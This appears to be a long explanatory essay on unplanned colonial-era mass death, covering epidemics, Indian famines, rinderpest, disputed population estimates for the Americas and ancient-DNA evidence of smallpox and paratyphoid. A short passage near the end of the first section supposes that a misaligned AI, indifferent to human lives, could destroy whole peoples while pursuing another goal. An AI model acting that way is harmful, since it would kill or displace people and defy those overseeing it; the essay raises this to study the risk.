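# Unintended mass death under colonial rule: epidemics, famine and lost food supplies, and what they suggest about indifferent AI

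## The cases and the terms needed to judge them

Between 1492 and the middle of the twentieth century, European states conquered or settled most of the Americas, Australia and the Pacific islands, and large parts of Asia and Africa. The populations of many of the peoples they reached fell, some by more than 90 percent. Soldiers and settlers killed large numbers outright, but historians attribute most of the deaths to introduced diseases, famine, cattle plague and the loss of land and game, which were mostly unplanned.

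People still dispute how many died and how far rulers could have known about the deaths or prevented them. Much of the dispute comes from loose use of words such as "unintended."

### The Columbian exchange

The largest of the losses began with the Columbian exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and germs between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus's voyage of 1492. Potatoes, maize and cassava went east and became staple foods in Europe, Africa and Asia. Sugar, coffee, livestock and settlers went west, and slave traders forced more than twelve million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas.

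Diseases crossed the Atlantic mostly towards the Americas. Smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus all arrived this way, and the only serious candidate for the opposite direction is syphilis, whose origin researchers still debate. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation, which is that most of these diseases first came to humans from farm animals, and the peoples of the Americas kept few.

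### Five groups of cases

Spain and Portugal, and later England, France and the Netherlands, took control of the Americas after 1492. Repeated epidemics followed, along with war, enslavement and hunger. Koch and colleagues estimate the population loss by 1600 at about 54.5 million people, with a middle range of 39 to 72 million. Other scholars' estimates of the starting population range from about 8 million to more than 110 million.

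In the Pacific the first epidemics often arrived with the first ships, before any European state governed the islands. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, looked at the few island populations with counts from before 1860 and found that most lost 20 to 70 percent of their people in a single event and then slowly recovered. Fiji's measles epidemic came with British rule. Its king went to Sydney to finalise the 1874 handover, his party brought the disease home, and nearly a quarter of Fijians died in 1875, according to *Microcosm of the Pacific*, a history of the colony's medical school.

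Amazonia belongs with the Pacific because first contacts there continued through the twentieth century, under independent South American states. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) lists 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed just over 11,000 people. The total is much smaller than in the other cases because the societies were small. The median epidemic killed 18 percent of a group of 180.

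India had repeated famines under British rule from the 1870s to 1943. *Historic Famines* (2024), the World Peace Foundation's list of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people, puts deaths in the largest at 6.1 million in 1876–78, 5.5 million in 1896–97 and 3 million in Bengal in 1942–44. Some estimates for 1876–78 are higher, and BRANCH's *Great Indian Famine of 1876–78* repeats a range of six to eleven million. Drought set off the nineteenth-century famines. The World Peace Foundation attributes the Bengal famine to wartime requisitioning, storm flooding and the failure of relief.

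Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and related animals, first swept Africa between about 1887 and 1898, while European powers were dividing up the continent. The review *Transboundary Diseases and One Health Approach Implications for Global Health Threats* estimates that it killed 90 percent of Africa's cattle. *Decision Support for Mitigation of Livestock Disease* gives 98 percent for eastern Africa, where the Maasai lost nearly all their herds.

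Human deaths are much harder to estimate. The World Peace Foundation lists 1.5 million for Ethiopia in 1888–92, where war and plunder also contributed and no European power yet ruled, and more than 100,000 for East Africa in 1896–1900. Rinderpest may also have contributed to later deaths. A sleeping sickness epidemic that began in Uganda in 1901 killed more than 200,000 people around Lake Victoria by 1905, a third of the region's population, and *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* calls a link with rinderpest probable.

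The last group is settler frontiers, where colonists took land for their own use rather than mainly taxing or employing the people who lived there. In North America, hunters and settlers destroyed the bison herds that fed the peoples of the Great Plains. The deaths that followed were part of a longer decline. In the estimates that Koch and colleagues collect, about a million Indigenous people remained in the United States and Canada by 1800, and the population fell to about half a million before it began to grow again.

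Britain began to colonise Australia in 1788. Alan Williams and colleagues combined two computer models, two genetic reconstructions and the radiocarbon record to estimate how many people lived there at the time. Dockrill (2026), in *Australia's Indigenous Population Was 7 Times Larger Than Estimated, Study Finds*, reports an estimate of 2.22 million, compared with 177,000 to 193,000 by 1861, with about 2.06 million excess deaths and an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.2 million. The team attributes the deaths mainly to disease, and also to violence.

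The five groups overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together. North America appears in both the first and the last, and most of Australia's dead probably died of the same kinds of infection that depopulated Pacific islands.

### Four ways of counting loss

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in the same place and period without the crisis. If 30,000 people die in a district in a normal year and 80,000 die in a famine year, the excess is 50,000. Nobody can observe the famine year without the famine, so researchers have to choose what counts as a normal year, and that choice can affect the result more than the count of actual deaths does.

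India between 1881 and 1920 is the extreme example. *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* gives 50 to 165 million excess deaths, depending on the assumed normal mortality. The range is this wide because India had somewhat under 300 million people, and changing the assumed yearly death rate by ten per thousand changes the forty-year total by more than 100 million. The figure is also far larger than any sum of famine deaths because it includes deaths above the assumed normal rate in years without famine, so the two are not directly comparable.

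A depopulation rate is the share of a region's pre-contact population lost, from all causes, by a stated later date. The pre-contact population is the number of people living there just before sustained contact with Europeans. If a population falls from 100,000 to 20,000 in fifty years, the rate over that period is 80 percent. Koch and colleagues estimate a rate of 90 percent for the Americas by 1600.

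The starting population is usually the largest source of uncertainty, since colonial officials counted only the survivors. For Australia, the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown suggested at least 250,000 to 300,000 people in 1788, and many later estimates used his figure as an anchor, as Torre (2026) explains in *New research reveals pre-colonial Indigenous population much larger than previously thought*. With a starting population of 250,000, the 1861 figures imply a net loss of some 65,000 people, or about a quarter, while a starting population of 2.22 million implies a loss of about two million, or over 90 percent. Official opinion had already shifted toward a higher number. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Year Book Australia, 2005* (2005) mentions archaeological evidence that the land could have supported 750,000 people, and other estimates above a million.

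A depopulation rate measures the difference between two population sizes, not the number of deaths. Part of that difference comes from children whom sick, hungry or separated parents never had. The rate also leaves out people who were born after contact and died young.

The case fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection, so 30 deaths among 200 infected people is a rate of 15 percent. It differs from the share of the whole population that dies, because some people escape infection. It can also be hard to establish. In 1911 a measles outbreak killed about 13 percent of the 2,401 people on the Pacific island of Rotuma. Cant, Shanks and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma*, fitted several models to the daily death records. If measles alone killed everyone whose death record named it, the case fatality rate was about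 14 percent. If measles weakened people's immune systems and gut infections then killed many of them, the rate for measles itself was about 3 percent. Both explanations fit the overall course of the deaths.

The last term is the virgin-soil epidemic, the historian Alfred Crosby's name for an epidemic in a population in which almost no one alive has encountered the disease before. Adults fall ill along with children, and few people are well enough to fetch water, cook or nurse. Koch and colleagues use a simple calculation to show what a series of such epidemics could do. If each new disease kills 30 percent of those still alive, then after eight, the number of major diseases on record in the Americas, just under 6 percent of the original population survives (0.7 to the eighth power).

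The sum assumes that every disease reaches everyone and that no children are born between epidemics, so it shows only that a loss above 90 percent is possible, not that it happened this way. The word "soil" can also wrongly suggest an inborn weakness. The term refers only to a lack of previous exposure, and Penman and colleagues reproduced the Pacific pattern in a model without any genetic change.

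### Four relations between an actor and a death

Even an accurate death toll does not show how the people in power were connected to the deaths. A governor, a company or a state can be connected to a death in any of four ways.

Some deaths are intended, meaning that the actor wants them, for their own sake or as a means to something else, and would consider the plan a failure if the victims lived. A colonial example is the German campaign of 1904 against the Herero and Nama in South West Africa, now Namibia. The World Peace Foundation classes it as genocide and estimates 80,000 excess deaths.

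Other deaths are foreseen and accepted. The actor expects people to die and goes on anyway, but would be just as satisfied if they survived. The Al Jazeera opinion article *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years* accuses the administrators of India of this, saying they watched millions starve and kept to their policies. Whether the accusation holds depends on what particular officials knew and when, which only their own papers can settle.

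Deaths can also be foreseeable but ignored, when the actor did not expect them though a reasonable person with the knowledge then available would have. Rotuma is close to a textbook case. After the Fijian disaster of 1875, the authorities kept a medical officer on the island to check new arrivals for infection. On 29 January 1911 the officer was away, and two people with measles came ashore. Nobody wanted an epidemic, but officials had created the post because they knew how deadly measles could be.

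Finally, some deaths are unforeseeable. The Spaniards who landed in the Caribbean in the 1490s had no germ theory and no similar earlier case to learn from. Even much later, the outsiders who set off epidemics on Pacific islands often had no obvious illness, as Penman and colleagues point out.

The relation depends on when a decision was made, and it can change while the process stays the same. A measles outbreak that no one could have predicted in the sixteenth century was predictable in 1875, and more so in 1879, when the first ship of indentured labourers from India reached Fiji with smallpox and cholera on board. Calling a death unintended means only that nobody aimed at it. The word covers both a famine that officials saw coming and an epidemic that nobody could have expected, so using it does not clear anyone of blame. Culpable indifference means continuing a course of action while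 knowing, or avoidably ignoring, that people will die of it. The legal and moral tests for it are separate from the death count.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that unplanned processes killed far more people under colonial expansion than deliberate killing did. In the Americas, the figure of 54.5 million is a population loss from all causes, including war and slavery. No estimate of deaths in massacres comes near 50 million, but how well the figure supports the claim depends on how much of the loss disease caused.

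Famine gives a smaller and clearer test. In the World Peace Foundation's list, the Indian famines of 1876–78, 1896–97 and 1942–44 add up to 14.6 million deaths. Five colonial wars between 1895 and 1907, in Cuba, the Philippines, South Africa, South West Africa and Tanganyika, where the listed causes of death include scorched earth, concentration camps or genocide, add up to about 1.4 million. The ratio is about ten to one in favour of the claim. The Congo Free State is harder to classify. The same list attributes 4.7 million deaths there between 1885 and 1908 to forced labour and forced displacement. Its rulers wanted the labour and not the deaths, but they deliberately imposed the system by force. The ratio drops to about two and a half to one if the Congo deaths count as deliberate killing, and rises to about fourteen to one if they count as unplanned.

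Some writers on AI care about the answer because they expect a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users want it to have, to be dangerous through indifference rather than hostility. If colonizers who mainly wanted land, silver or revenue destroyed whole peoples without intending to, a powerful AI that gives no weight to human lives might do the same while pursuing some other goal.

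## Colonial head counts and tribute lists: how large the American collapse was

Koch and colleagues reached their figure of 54.5 million by subtracting the population of the Americas in 1600 from the population in 1492. Nobody counted either population. Spanish officials began counting Indigenous taxpayers on the mainland only in the mid-sixteenth century, a generation after the first epidemics, so historians have to work backwards from those lists to estimate earlier populations. Much of the argument is about central Mexico because it has the fullest records.

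### From tax lists to people

The physiologist Sherburne Cook and the historian Woodrow Borah worked on the problem together for about 25 years, and many historians still use their numbers. The population series in their *Essays in Population History* (Cook and Borah, 1979) falls by more than 95 percent in under ninety years. The evidence is thinner for the years closer to the conquest.

| Year | Indigenous population of central Mexico | Evidence |
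|---|---|---|
| 1518 | 25.2 million | Lists of tribute owed to the Aztec rulers |
| 1532 | 16.8 million | Goods and labour owed to the Spaniards |
| 1548 | 6.3 million | A royal inspection covering about half the colony |
| 1568 | 2.65 million | Counts of taxpayers in about 90 percent of towns |
| 1605 | 1.075 million | A small sample of towns that had shrunk so far that officials merged them |

The population figure for 1568 comes from counts that officials made during a tax reform, and 1568 is the average date of those counts. Officials counted tributaries, with a married couple as roughly one tributary and a widowed or single adult as half. Cook and Borah multiply the number of tributaries by 2.8 to estimate the population. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023), in *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI*, reject the figures for 1518 and 1532 and doubt the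 one for 1548, but they accept 2.65 million for 1568, as almost every specialist does.

Tax lists from before the 1560s rarely give the number of taxpayers. A typical entry is a bundle of goods and labour, such as sixty loads of maize every twenty days and twenty workers for the mines. Getting from there to a population takes five steps:

1. Put a money value on the goods, using whatever market prices survive.
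2. Divide by the amount that one household is thought to have paid. The result is the number of tributaries.
3. Multiply by the number of people per tributary.
4. Add the people who paid the crown nothing, such as nobles, church servants and *mayeques* (dependent labourers on nobles' land).
5. Fill in the towns missing from the list, using the ratio between early and later figures in towns that have both.

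For the eve of the conquest, Cook and Borah applied similar reasoning to the tribute that the Aztec rulers had collected.

A population estimate based on tribute can double or halve when the assumed payment per household and household size each change by no more than 40 percent. A hypothetical town that owed goods worth 14,000 reales a year (eight reales made a silver peso) would have had 1,400 households and 5,600 people if each household paid 10 reales and had 4 members. It would have had 11,200 people if each household paid 7 reales and had 5.6 members, and 2,800 if each paid 14 reales and had 2.8 members.

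### How far the assumptions can be off

The real uncertainties are much larger than 40 percent. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró point out that, by Cook and Borah's own calculations, tribute in the late 1540s was about 2 reales a head in the town of Tula and 63 in Cuautepec. A gap of thirty-one to one could not have arisen if tribute had followed population at all closely. Prices add to the uncertainty. In 1569 a fanega of maize (a Spanish grain measure) cost 8 reales in one town and 1.5 in another, and Cook and Borah had only three maize prices for 1530 to 1534. For 1532 they could compare tribute with population in only three towns.

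The 1518 figure also depends on the assumption that Aztec tribute was proportional to population. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró argue that tribute depended more on how hard a province had resisted conquest, what it produced and how easily porters could carry the goods to the capital.

In 1980 Rudolph Zambardino redid the calculation, carrying the uncertainty of each assumption forward to the next. He got a range of 2.7 to 35 million for 1532 and 2.2 to 28 million for 1519. The second range is so wide that it includes both Cook and Borah's figure and a population smaller than the one officials counted in 1568, so its midpoint is not very reliable either.

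The most telling example in Rosenblat's *La población de América en 1492* (1967) is the province of Tlaxcala. The inspection of 1548 left it out, so Cook and Borah needed another source. A viceroy who had toured the province wrote in 1562 that it had 50,000 tributaries, including more than 11,000 nobles who paid nothing. In the same year, a former court official testified that he had counted 170,000 households there some thirty years earlier. Cook and Borah settled on 100,000 tributaries and multiplied by 2.8 to get 280,000 people. They then added half for exempt townspeople, which makes 420,000, and half of that total for *mayeques*, which makes 630,000. The viceroy's figure, which already included the nobles, gives 140,000 with the same multiplier.

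Part of that gap could reflect deaths between 1548 and 1562. But Cook and Borah put Tlaxcala at 165,000 in 1568, so if the larger figure is right, the province lost nearly three-quarters of its people in twenty years. They estimate that the population of central Mexico as a whole fell by 58 percent over the same two decades, and Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró find no severe epidemic between 1549 and 1575. Other historians do list a deadly outbreak in 1563–64. Even so, the most likely explanation for much of the drop is that the 1548 figure is too high.

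The additions for exempt people are the main reason to think so. In the town of Acatitlán the inspectors recorded 413 people, 140 of them married men who paid tribute. Cook and Borah took this to mean that three-quarters of the inhabitants were exempt. Rosenblat answers that 413 people to 140 married men is just under three to a family, which is normal, and that the "exempt" were wives, children and old people whom the multiplier had already included. Some addition is still justified, because *mayeques* existed and came onto the tax rolls in the 1560s, but scholars dispute how many there were.

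Rosenblat also noticed that the two men announced a figure of about 25 million in 1960, before they had studied the Aztec tribute lists and derived 25.2 million from them. They had extended the curve of later figures back to 1519 and got 32, 40 or 50 million, depending on the kind of scale they used.

### High counters and low counters

Rosenblat estimated that central Mexico had about 4 million people in 1519. He worked backward from the better-documented later figures, adding only the deaths he thought the documents required. This method has the opposite fault of counting too few deaths. McCaa (1995), in *Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?*, objects that Rosenblat ignores the smallpox epidemic of 1520–21, for which eyewitness accounts survive in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. People who died then could not appear in any Spanish tax list. If smallpox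 killed 30 to 50 percent, the range that Koch and colleagues take from earlier studies, 4 million people after the epidemic would mean 5.7 to 8 million before it.

The highest figures come from the anthropologist Henry Dobyns, who in 1966 worked from each region's low point, the smallest size its population reached before it began to grow again. For Central America, he multiplied a low point of 540,000 around 1650 by 20 and by 25 to get 10.8 and 13.5 million. The multipliers assume that 95 or 96 percent of the people had disappeared, but the size of that loss is what is in dispute. Dobyns based them on better-documented regions such as Mexico, where the ratio also depends on a disputed starting population. His figures for central Mexico went as high as 52 million, and his total for the Americas was about 112 million.

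The historian David Henige attacked the high estimates in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998). *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed*, a post on Book and Sword, a blog by a historian of the ancient world, summarises his objection. Most estimates start from a number in a traveller's account or a colonial record, which may come from another story and not from a count. Researchers then multiply and divide that number until the result seems right, but this can't correct an error in the original figure. The criticism applies most to high estimates because they involve more multiplication, but a low estimate that treats a late census as the original population is no better founded.

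The population collapsed under both the high and low starting estimates, but the death toll differs greatly between them. If the population fell from 25.2 million to 1.075 million by 1605, the loss was 96 percent, or about 24 million people. If it started at 4 million, the loss was 73 percent, or about 3 million people. Some historians put the population in 1607 at 1.5 to 2 million, which would still be a loss of at least half from Rosenblat's starting figure, or 2 to 3 million people.

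Comparing the same towns at two dates avoids most of this problem, because an error in the assumed number of people per tributary affects both counts. In 1942 George Kubler, a historian of architecture, made this comparison for 156 *encomiendas*, groups of towns whose tribute the crown had granted to a Spaniard. He estimated that their population fell about 60 percent between 1520 and 1595, with partial recoveries between epidemics, though he had to rely on chronicles and building records for the years before 1545. Cook and Borah later matched 206 places on the central plateau in the lists of 1568 and in a report of 1646 whose counts date on average from the early 1620s. The population of these places fell 77 percent, from 1,321,329 to 303,717. Cook and Borah assumed 2.8 people per tributary for the earlier counts and 3.4 for the later ones, and using 2.8 for both would make the fall 81 percent.

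These percentages don't measure deaths alone either. Families left their towns for mines, estates and cities, partly to escape the tax, and Cook and Borah describe the early seventeenth-century tribute office as fraudulent and inept. But a fall of more than three-quarters in about 55 years, after the worst of the early epidemics, is too large for migration and bad records alone to explain. The relative differences between regions are also fairly secure. According to *Indian population patterns in colonial Spanish America*, critics who would cut the 25.2 million by more than half still accept that the coasts lost a larger share of their people than the highlands.

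### Hispaniola: from 60,000 to 8 million

Published estimates of the 1492 population of Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, run from 60,000 to 8 million. The first island-wide count, in 1508, found 60,000 people. The lowest estimate assumes that almost nobody had died in the sixteen years after Columbus landed, although eyewitnesses described war, hunger and forced labour. Cook and Borah made the highest estimate. Henige objected to their ratio of workers to population, the steady curve of decline they assumed for 1492–96, and their use of a tribute count supposedly made in 1496.

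Many modern estimates go back to Bartolomé de las Casas, the Dominican friar who campaigned against Spanish cruelty and wrote of three to four million inhabitants. Much of this rests on an older figure of 1.1 million, which Rosenblat traced. A Dominican treatise of 1517 gives it as the number of heads of family, which would mean at least 4.4 million people, while a letter of 1519 gives it as the number of persons, counted by Columbus's brother. Las Casas had heard from an archbishop that Columbus himself did the counting. The 1519 letter also reports that a bishop who handled the affairs of the Indies thought the true number was 600,000. Rosenblat found no trace of the count in any document of the time, and concluded that the figure was hearsay that probably began with Columbus, who habitually exaggerated.

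Las Casas also wrote, in a less noticed passage, that less than a third of the island's people were left by 1506. Since about 60,000 were alive in 1508, this implies a starting population not far above 180,000. Rosenblat preferred 100,000, give or take 20 percent. For the Caribbean as a whole, most estimates cited by Koch and colleagues lie between 300,000 and 500,000, and estimates from ancient DNA support the lower figures.

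The loss by 1508 is 40 percent if the island began with 100,000 people and 98.5 percent if it began with 4 million. (Koch and colleagues print 85 percent for the second case, which would fit a start of 400,000.) By the middle of the century almost no native islanders were left on either estimate, so the low and high estimates differ in how many people were lost.

### Sixty million from 119 estimates

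Koch and colleagues wanted a population total for the whole hemisphere so that they could estimate how much abandoned farmland had returned to forest and taken up carbon. They collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, from 26 for the Inca territory to 6 for the southern and northern edges of South America. They did not judge the quality of the estimates, and if a study gave a range, they entered both ends.

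They then added up the regional estimates in every possible combination, taking one from each region. If the estimates were 2 and 6 million for one region and 1 and 5 million for another, the four sums would be 3, 7, 7 and 11 million, with a central value of 7 million. Seven regions with many estimates each gave about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations. The central value was 60.5 million people in 1492, and the middle half of the sums (the interquartile range) ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Drawing combinations at random gave 64.1 million.

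They could not estimate the number of survivors the same way, because only seven regional estimates existed for 1600–1650, and none for Amazonia. Instead, they subtracted the median of the published totals for 1600, six million, from their pre-contact estimate. This gives the familiar loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 percent.

Koch and colleagues' figures imply 54.4 million deaths, from a starting population of 60.5 million and 6.1 million survivors. Popular accounts often give 56 million, which may be a slip, since Koch and colleagues also estimate that people abandoned 55.8 million hectares of farmland.

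The estimated loss rate of 87 to 92 percent looks precise because only the starting population varies, while the number of survivors is fixed at six million. Published population totals for the years 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. With 14.4 million survivors, the loss would be 46 million, or 76 percent.

Pooling estimates does correct for the oddities of individual scholars. The median for a region barely changes whether the highest estimate is 30 million or 50 million, and nobody can get the answer they want by picking a favourite. Pooling also shows how much scholars disagree, which a single "best estimate" does not.

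But the 119 estimates aren't all separate evidence, since several of the Caribbean ones are different readings of the same friar's report. The method also treats the regions as independent, so a high guess for Mexico is often added to a low one for the Andes and the errors partly cancel. In practice, scholars who estimate high for one region tend to estimate high for the others, because they apply the same ratios everywhere. Individual scholars' totals for the hemisphere therefore span a much wider range than the pooled one. With the same six million survivors, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 1939 total implies a loss of 29 percent, Rosenblat's 55 percent and Dobyns's 94 percent.

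Book and Sword adds that guesses of this kind have a rough minimum, set by later counts of survivors, but no maximum. Any average of them will therefore tend to be too large. Using the median reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Averaging the estimates also can't settle a disagreement between theories. Estimates for Amazonia run from 1 to 20 million, partly because archaeologists disagree about whether people in 1492 farmed large areas of the forest or lived mainly by hunting and fishing, with a few gardens. If either side is right, the population was probably near one end of the range and far from the midpoint.

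## Graves, ancient DNA, soils and ice: physical evidence from the Americas

Spanish tax lists record a falling population but not what people died of. To check the written record, archaeologists and geneticists have looked for graves, for germs in teeth and bones, and for the changes in charcoal, pollen and air trapped in ice that follow when a population shrinks. They have confirmed that Old World diseases reached Indigenous communities. But they have not found most of the dead, and some researchers date the first declines to centuries before Columbus.

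### How a germ survives in a tooth

A germ that circulates in the blood also reaches the soft pulp inside the teeth. After death, the hard tissue around the pulp can protect some of the germ's DNA for centuries. Geneticists grind part of the tooth to powder, extract all the DNA and read millions of short fragments, which software compares with known genomes. Most of the DNA comes from soil microbes that colonised the body, and many of these are close relatives of disease germs, so false matches are common.

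Arning and Wilson (2020), in *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*, describe the main checks for whether DNA is ancient. Old DNA breaks into pieces that are usually shorter than 100 base pairs (the letters of the genetic code). Near the broken ends, the letter C decays into a form that machines read as T. Fragments without this damage are probably modern contamination. The check can still mislead, because bacteria that entered the body soon after burial show similar damage. When researchers find a few genuine fragments, they can look for more with capture, which uses strands of genetic material matching the suspected germ as bait.

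Ancient DNA testing misses some of the most important suspected diseases because measles, mumps and influenza viruses carry their genes as RNA, which breaks down much faster than DNA. Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*, consider it implausible that anyone will recover ancient measles virus from the colonial dead. The early measles genome they mention came from a twentieth-century specimen preserved in formalin. A person whose skeleton tests negative for every pathogen may therefore still have died of measles.

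### Smallpox in northern Chile

In July 2026, Bruno Romero González and colleagues published in *Science* the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. The genomes came from bodies buried at Camarones 9, a cemetery of the Inca and early colonial periods in northern Chile, where the desert had mummified the dead. The team had sampled the remains to study ancestry and found smallpox by accident, according to Scientific American's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*.

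Two of the 13 people tested, a woman in her early thirties and a man of about 20, had the smallpox virus in a thigh bone. Both lived sometime between 1492 and 1631. Scott's *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies* reports that neither had detectable European ancestry. Their viruses were more than 99.9 percent identical, so the two people probably caught smallpox in the same outbreak or from the same circulating strain.

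*Telltale DNA*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, dates the now-extinct smallpox strain's split from a European branch of the virus to about 1296. On the family tree, the strain lies between Viking-age and twentieth-century strains. Finding smallpox with European relatives in two Indigenous people of this period is strong evidence that colonisation brought the disease to South America.

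The find is much weaker evidence of how many people smallpox killed. Two positives out of 13 don't give an infection rate, because some of the others may have died before the virus arrived, and the DNA at the site was in such poor condition that a negative test proves little. The genomes also can't show that smallpox killed the two people who had it, but the virus does not stay in the body for years, so both were probably ill or had only just recovered when they died.

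Skin and bone are also unreliable evidence of smallpox. Some of the mummies at Camarones 9 have small lesions that researchers had attributed to arsenic, but some of these may be from smallpox. Researchers made the opposite mistake with a child who died in Italy nearly 500 years ago and was thought to be the country's oldest physical evidence of smallpox. Geneticists instead found hepatitis B in the body, which can cause a similar rash (Zimmer 2026, *The New York Times*). In Peru, the bioarchaeologist Khrystyne Tschinkel diagnosed smallpox in two toddlers from the lesions on their bones, but many victims have no such lesions.

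The genomes also raise doubts about how deadly the sixteenth-century virus was. Smallpox lost the use of genes as it adapted to humans, and the better-preserved Chilean genome already had 49 missing or broken genes. Strains from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe had lost more. Some geneticists suspect that the virus became more lethal as it lost genes, which would make death rates from later centuries a poor guide to those of the 1520s. This is still speculative, because broken genes alone do not show how sick people became. Shigeki Nakagome, a member of the team, thinks that even a milder virus could have done great damage among people with no previous exposure.

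### The fever of 1545

Historians have argued for more than a century about what caused the worst epidemics in Mexico, and smallpox is not the main suspected cause. Nahuatl speakers called these outbreaks *cocoliztli*, or pestilence, and Blevins and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 10 million deaths in two of them.

Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018) looked for pathogen DNA at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in the highlands of Oaxaca in southern Mexico. An estimated 800 or more people are buried in the town's main square, most of them in graves with several bodies. The square is the only known cemetery that historical evidence connects with the epidemic of 1545–50. The team tested 24 people from the square and five from a cemetery in the churchyard, who had died before the Spaniards arrived.

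Researchers compared about a million pairs of DNA readings per tooth with 6,247 bacterial genomes. Three teeth held between 365 and 659 fragments of *Salmonella enterica*. Seven more people had traces of it, and all ten were clearly positive after DNA capture, a method that concentrates the target DNA in a sample. The strain was Paratyphi C, which causes paratyphoid, a fever similar to typhoid that spreads through contaminated food and water. The five earlier skeletons and the soil tested negative.

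Ten out of 24 is a high rate for a method that misses many infections. The team calls Paratyphi C a strong candidate for the cause. A stronger claim would not be safe, because they searched only for bacteria and DNA viruses and would have missed an RNA virus. Kirsten Bos, a member of the team, said in AFP's *500 years later, scientists finger germ behind Mexican 'pestilence'* (2018) that they could not be certain.

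Colonial witnesses described heavy bleeding, dark urine and death within three or four days, which fit a different kind of disease. Given the symptoms and the speed of death, Blevins and colleagues think a haemorrhagic virus, one that causes severe bleeding, is possible. Untreated typhoid and paratyphoid fevers kill 10 to 20 percent of patients, according to de-Dios, Carrión and colleagues (2021), in *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona*. That rate would be low for an epidemic on the scale of 1545, unless hunger or a second infection raised it.

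The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. To show that a germ caused an epidemic, researchers need to find it more often in its victims than in people from the same place and period who died of something else. The churchyard skeletons can't be used for this comparison because they date from before the germ is likely to have arrived. If paratyphoid became common after the conquest, any colonial cemetery might contain it.

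Some evidence suggests that Paratyphi C did become common. *Ancient genomic insights into Salmonella enterica Paratyphi C from Central Mexico* (Guevara Flores, Bravo-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on seven people buried in Mexico City between 1800 and 1940. One of them, a young woman who did not die in a major epidemic, carried Paratyphi C. Her strain and the Oaxaca strains separated about 516 years ago, close to the start of colonial rule, so the bacterium probably arrived with Europeans and then spread within Mexico.

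The Barcelona soldier is another reason for caution about written diagnoses. Chroniclers described a pestilence among the Spanish troops besieging the city in 1651–52, and historians took it for plague. De-Dios and colleagues tested the teeth of two soldiers and found no solid trace of plague in either, but one carried a relative of the Mexican Paratyphi C. Two soldiers are too few to rule out plague, but the result shows that relatives of the Mexican strain were also present in Spain.

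### Viruses from the slave trade

Some of the diseases came from Africa on European slave ships. For *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (2021), Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues sampled 21 people from the royal hospital for Indigenous patients in Mexico City and five from a chapel in the south of the city. Archaeologists had recovered more than 600 skeletons from mass burials at the hospital. The bait used to capture viral DNA covered 29 viruses, including parts of the smallpox genome.

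Researchers recovered hepatitis B from one person and parvovirus B19, which causes a rash and can cause severe anaemia, from three others. All four viral genomes resemble African strains. The three hospital patients had African ancestry, and the chemistry of two patients' teeth matches a childhood in West Africa. The fourth carrier, from the chapel, was Indigenous, so the virus had passed from one population to the other.

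The sample can't show how common these infections were, because the team selected hospital teeth that had signs of African origin. It also could not tell whether either virus killed its carrier, since hepatitis B can last for decades and other researchers have found both viruses in ordinary graves. The team still sees possible links with the epidemics. Parvovirus infection looks enough like measles that some colonial "measles" may have been something else, and doctors who opened the bodies of *cocoliztli* victims in 1576 described damaged livers and jaundice. These observations justify further study but don't establish a link. The team found no smallpox. Some fragments at first resembled poxviruses, but they matched a sequence that repeats throughout human DNA.

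Blevins and colleagues use the same method to trace how other diseases arrived. The more dangerous form of malaria probably came from Africa with the slave trade, and a second form came from Europe. Coastal peoples of Peru had caught a strain of tuberculosis from seals or sea lions long before 1492, and a European strain later replaced it.

### The missing graves

For a 2026 review, Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues searched the archaeological and historical record of the Great Plains, the Pacific Northwest, Mexico, Panama and Peru for the dead of the smallpox epidemics. They found no colonial-period mass grave or unusual burial that anyone has attributed to smallpox, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026). Tschinkel, who reviewed the Chilean study for *Science*, asked of the millions presumed dead: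 "Where are they? What happened to them?"

There are mass graves from colonial epidemics, including one in the square at Teposcolula-Yucundaa and others at the hospital in Mexico City, but none is known to contain evidence of smallpox.

Garcia-Putnam and colleagues suggest several reasons. Archaeologists may not have dug in the right places. So many people may have died at once that nobody was left to bury them, which is plausible for a village but less so for a city with a working hospital and clergy. Missionaries imposed Christian burial, which could have changed how communities treated the victims' bodies. Survivors also moved away. In the oral histories of the Guna people of Panama, epidemics are one reason their ancestors left the mainland for the islands where many Guna live now.

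Diseases are hard to identify even where bones survive. Smallpox usually kills before it marks the skeleton, and the acidic soils of Panama and other tropical regions destroy the DNA that could identify it. Testing destroys a piece of the body, so it needs the consent of descendant communities. Conditions for preservation are better in Peru and the Pacific Northwest, but researchers would first have to find the graves.

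The absence of graves is weaker evidence against mass death than it seems. In a population of 60 million with a death rate of 30 per thousand, 1.8 million people die in an ordinary year, while a loss of 54.5 million over a century averages about half a million a year. Archaeologists have found only a tiny fraction of the ordinary dead, and epidemic victims buried in single graves would look no different from them.

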